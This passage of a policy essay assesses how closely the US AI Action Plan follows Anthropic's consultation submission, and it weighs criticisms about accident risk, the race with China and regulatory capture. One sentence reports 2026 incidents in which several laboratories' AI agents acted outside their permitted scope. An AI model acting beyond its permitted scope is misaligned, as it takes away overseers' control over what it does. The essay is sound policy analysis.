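If the drafters had relied heavily on Anthropic, the plan would probably include some of the company's more unusual proposals, such as the 50-gigawatt target, a lower limit on small chip orders, AI questions in the Time Use Survey or the study of the tax base. It includes none of them. It also offers no money to BIS, although most of the submissions that Just Security compared called for a stronger bureau, with more funding among the suggestions.

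The same exercise would make other respondents look influential. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to strengthen the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, including checks on customers. The plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and would enforce that requirement. Anthropic's submission does not mention the subject. But OSTP had already published a screening framework in September 2024, so the first test would also weaken the advocacy group's claim to credit.

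### What officials have said

Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then OSTP's senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology, as the plan's main staff drafter. A detailed account from him of which comments he read and used would be better evidence than any comparison of texts. It would still leave some doubt, because Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan and could have changed the staff draft.

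Official statements about the consultation are much more general. Lima-Strong reports that before the plan was written, Parker, OSTP's second-in-command, called the consultation the "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance". Neither the plan nor the White House's announcement names a particular respondent as the source of any action, and under the terms of the consultation, officials did not have to.

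The day after publication, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* reprinted praise from dozens of companies and associations, including Anthropic's claim of credit and similar claims from others. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors was encouraged to see several of its March recommendations reflected in the plan, and the Business Software Alliance said the plan advanced its key recommendations on AI talent. By reprinting these claims, the White House showed that it was happy for respondents to feel heard, but it did not confirm that any of them had changed the text.

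### Anthropic's verdict on the plan

Anthropic's response to the plan was favorable overall. It welcomed the plan's approach to infrastructure, federal adoption, safety testing and security, and called the emphasis on preventing misuse and preparing for future risks "appropriate and excellent". It asked the administration to keep investing in CAISI and to focus the center on the most acute national security risks. Its main reservations were about transparency and the H20 chip.

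Anthropic praised some parts of the plan that it had not asked for in its submission. These included research on interpretability and control, and the continuation of the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. A reader could easily make the mistake of crediting Anthropic with everything it praised.

Anthropic listed four proposals on federal adoption that it described as closely aligned with its recommendations. The first was that OMB should address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles". That exact wording appears in Anthropic's submission but not in the plan. The plan instead gives OMB a part in six actions: the review of rules that hinder AI, the procurement toolbox, the pilots at high-impact public services, the funding advice about state AI laws, the overdue regulations on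 access to federal data, and the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

The toolbox deals with some procurement limitations, and the review of rules might remove some obstacles within programs, but none of the six actions addresses a shortage of resources.

Anthropic also credited the plan with updating procurement standards to remove barriers to deployment. The plan does recommend updating procurement guidelines, but to restrict contracts to developers of "objective" models, which adds a condition for suppliers. Anthropic described the other two items on its list more fairly. The plan does include a public request for information on rules that hold AI back, and several measures on defense adoption that involve private companies.

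The most likely explanation for the errors is haste. Anthropic published its response on the same day as the plan, which had more than 100 actions, and whoever wrote the response may have started from Anthropic's submission and looked for matches. The company also had a reason to count matches generously, because it wanted to show a skeptical administration how much the two agreed on.

Anthropic's claim that "many" of the plan's recommendations reflect its submission is fair if "reflect" means that the two texts make similar recommendations, since 16 of the 30 requests have some counterpart in the plan. The evidence does not support the claim if it means that the drafters took many of their ideas from Anthropic. Near the end of the same statement, the company wrote more cautiously of "alignment" and a "shared understanding".

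The White House quoted both versions. It cut the passages on transparency and the H20, leaving only a closing reference to catastrophic risks and strong export controls. Anyone who read only the quotation would have thought Anthropic was much more satisfied than it was.

### Misuse, accidents and the race with China

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticized the recommendations under an automated copy of Anthropic's announcement. The commenter complained that they were all about misuse and going faster to beat China, with nothing on accidents. The commenter argued that something could go wrong without an evil person involved, and that preventing this might mean changing what developers build instead of testing it afterwards, just as cars need seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit.

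"Nothing" is slightly too strong, because one request, for a study of highly agentic models, explicitly covered control over the models themselves. Government testers with good access could also discover dangerous behavior that no user had asked for. In March 2025, a request about foreign spies probably had a better chance with this administration than one about AI escaping human control.

Even so, the criticism is largely right. One request in 30 is very little for a company that expected AI systems to work on their own for weeks within about two years. If that forecast was sound, the behavior of such systems deserved more than a study. The AI Action Plan went further than Anthropic had asked, recommending a research program on interpretability and control. The incidents of 2026, in which several laboratories' agents acted outside their permitted scope, have made Anthropic's omission look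 worse.

A second criticism is that talk of competition can bring about the race it describes. Anthropic wrote of ensuring that America "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries". If American officials think that China is racing, they have a reason to speed up and skip precautions. Chinese officials can see this and draw the same conclusion about America, which makes each government's fear more accurate.

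The vocabulary alone is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. OSTP collected comments under an order whose stated aim was American AI dominance, and OpenAI, Google and Americans for Responsible Innovation all quoted that order in their submissions. Anthropic's defenders can also point out that export controls and better security slow a rival without requiring American developers to hurry. A longer lead could give those developers time to test their models properly.

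But Anthropic never proposed using the lead that way. None of its requests would slow an American developer or delay a release, and none involves talks with China about shared risks. Several, including the energy target, would speed up American development. The argument that a lead gives time for caution depends on a plan for using that time, and the submission does not contain one.

### Commercial interest and the charge of regulatory capture

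The third criticism is that the recommendations suit Anthropic's business. Some plainly do, particularly those on energy and federal purchases, but the picture is more mixed when they are compared with what its competitors wanted. OpenAI asked for liability protections for participating companies, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. Google wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier AI. It also wanted copyright exceptions for training, easier challenges to AI patents, and export rules that were lighter on American cloud providers.

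Anthropic's submission contains none of these requests. Anthropic also accepted that the government might require it and other developers to test their models, and it called for export restrictions on certain model weights, which could have limited its own business. A skeptic could reply that Anthropic would still benefit if OpenAI and Google won their arguments on copyright, and that testing requirements burden large companies less than small ones. But a recommendation can be both profitable and right, so the commercial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence more carefully, not to reject the recommendations without checking it.

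The most prominent version of the charge came from Sacks, the President's AI adviser, who accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing *regulatory capture* through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage, usually at the expense of competitors. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about the dangers of advanced AI. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

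Amodei replied in a public statement a week later. He listed areas of agreement with the administration, including Anthropic's praise for the plan, its support for expanding energy supply and its contract with the Defense Department. He also pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's main customers, and that California's SB 53, which the company had endorsed, exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

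The exemption is a good answer to the concern about small start-ups but a weaker one to the broader suspicion, because a company that already publishes its safety policies still gains something when the law makes its large competitors do the same. Sacks complained mainly about state laws, which Anthropic had not requested in March.

The exchange shows how little the overlap had improved Anthropic's standing with the administration. Three months after the White House reprinted Anthropic's praise, Sacks, who had signed the plan, was treating the company as an opponent, and the Pentagon dispute of early 2026 made relations worse. This makes it hard to see later government actions that match Anthropic's requests as favors to the company. But Sacks did not speak for every office. CAISI kept testing Anthropic's models, and his October remarks are poor evidence of how OSTP's staff had read the submission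 in the spring.
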